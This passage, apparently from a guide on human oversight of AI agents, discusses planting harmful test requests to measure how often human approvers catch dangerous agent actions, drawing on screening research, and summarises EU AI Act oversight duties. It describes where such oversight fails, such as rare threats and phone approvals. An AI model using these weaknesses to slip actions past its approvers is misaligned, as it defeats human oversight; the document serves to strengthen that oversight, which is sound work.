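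Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find real threats. They think it is more useful for comparing screeners, partly because those who do better on planted threats also do better on a certification test.

A trial comparing approval settings can go wrong if approvers can see a flaw in the tests in only one setting. For example, a planted command might name a folder that doesn't exist, which an approver could notice only at a desk. Before the trial, a few colleagues who won't take part should try to tell planted requests from real ones on each device.

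Tests also have to be rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and so gather less evidence. They also become less willing to report a target. An approver who almost never sees a harmful request may similarly open fewer details.

Researchers can plant test cases without making them common. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped images of known cancers into the normal breast screening work of a 14-radiologist practice, raising the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Rarity is a likely reason, but decisions in the clinic and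 the laboratory also differ in other ways.

An approver who answers 20 requests a day, five days a week, could get one test a week, or about one in 100 requests. At that rate, comparing phones and desks with 36 approvers would take ten weeks.

### When the tests change how people decide

Planted dangers may make approvers suspicious of safe requests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes two experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task. In the second, people found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, so they became no better at telling targets from harmless images. If the same happened to approver A from the earlier example, false refusals would rise from 20 to about 60 of the 990 acceptable requests. The researchers added the fake targets to make targets seem common, so one test a week should have a weaker effect. The team can check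 by comparing the false refusal rate before and during the trial.

Approvers may also become more alert after learning that they missed a test. Because the order of settings is random, this can raise catch rates about equally on phones and at desks. Each person's first test therefore gives the best estimate of how they normally decide.

Secret tests could damage trust. The team should tell approvers in advance that it will run tests and what it will do with the results, but not when the tests will happen. It shouldn't use the results to judge individual approvers, as airports do, because ten tests per person are far too few. If every approver had a true catch rate of 20%, luck alone would lead about one in nine to catch none of the ten tests and about one in eight to catch at least four. Approvers who fear a bad score may also start refusing anything doubtful.

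More seriously, an approver may refuse a real attack, assume it was a test and tell nobody. The software should therefore show after a refusal whether the request was real.

Short tests add little work. At 90 seconds each, 360 tests take nine hours in total, or 15 minutes per approver over ten weeks. They should still count toward each approver's daily limit on requests.

### What Article 14 requires

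The EU AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those for certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and public services, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only tidies code branches is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably is. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, general-purpose agents could also count as high-risk under draft guidelines if their documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human approver doesn't by itself exempt a provider from the rules.

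Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The system's design must enable overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
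- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The article sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on requests, and it doesn't mention phones or night work. Its only number is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and normally to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

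None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

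A European standard may eventually give more detail. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on reaction time. According to DIN, the public could comment until October 2026.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, for example to confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training. This takes little effort, but an approver may have both and still miss most harmful actions. Researchers can instead test whether overseers notice errors and intervene, which gives better evidence but takes time and expertise. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two.

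A trial with seeded tests is evidence of the second kind. It can show that approvers catch far fewer dangerous requests on phones, and that a new screen or a delay helps. It can't prove compliance, because nobody has defined what catch rate makes oversight "effective". It also covers only the kinds of harm the team thought to seed. Unfair treatment of job applicants, for example, is hard to seed when people disagree about what is fair.

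A bad result may also create legal duties. Once Article 26 applies, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, as the Act defines the term, must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a company can claim in hindsight that almost any form of oversight was the best possible. To guard against this, a team can write down, before it sends the first test, the lowest catch rate it will accept and what it will do if approvers fall below it.
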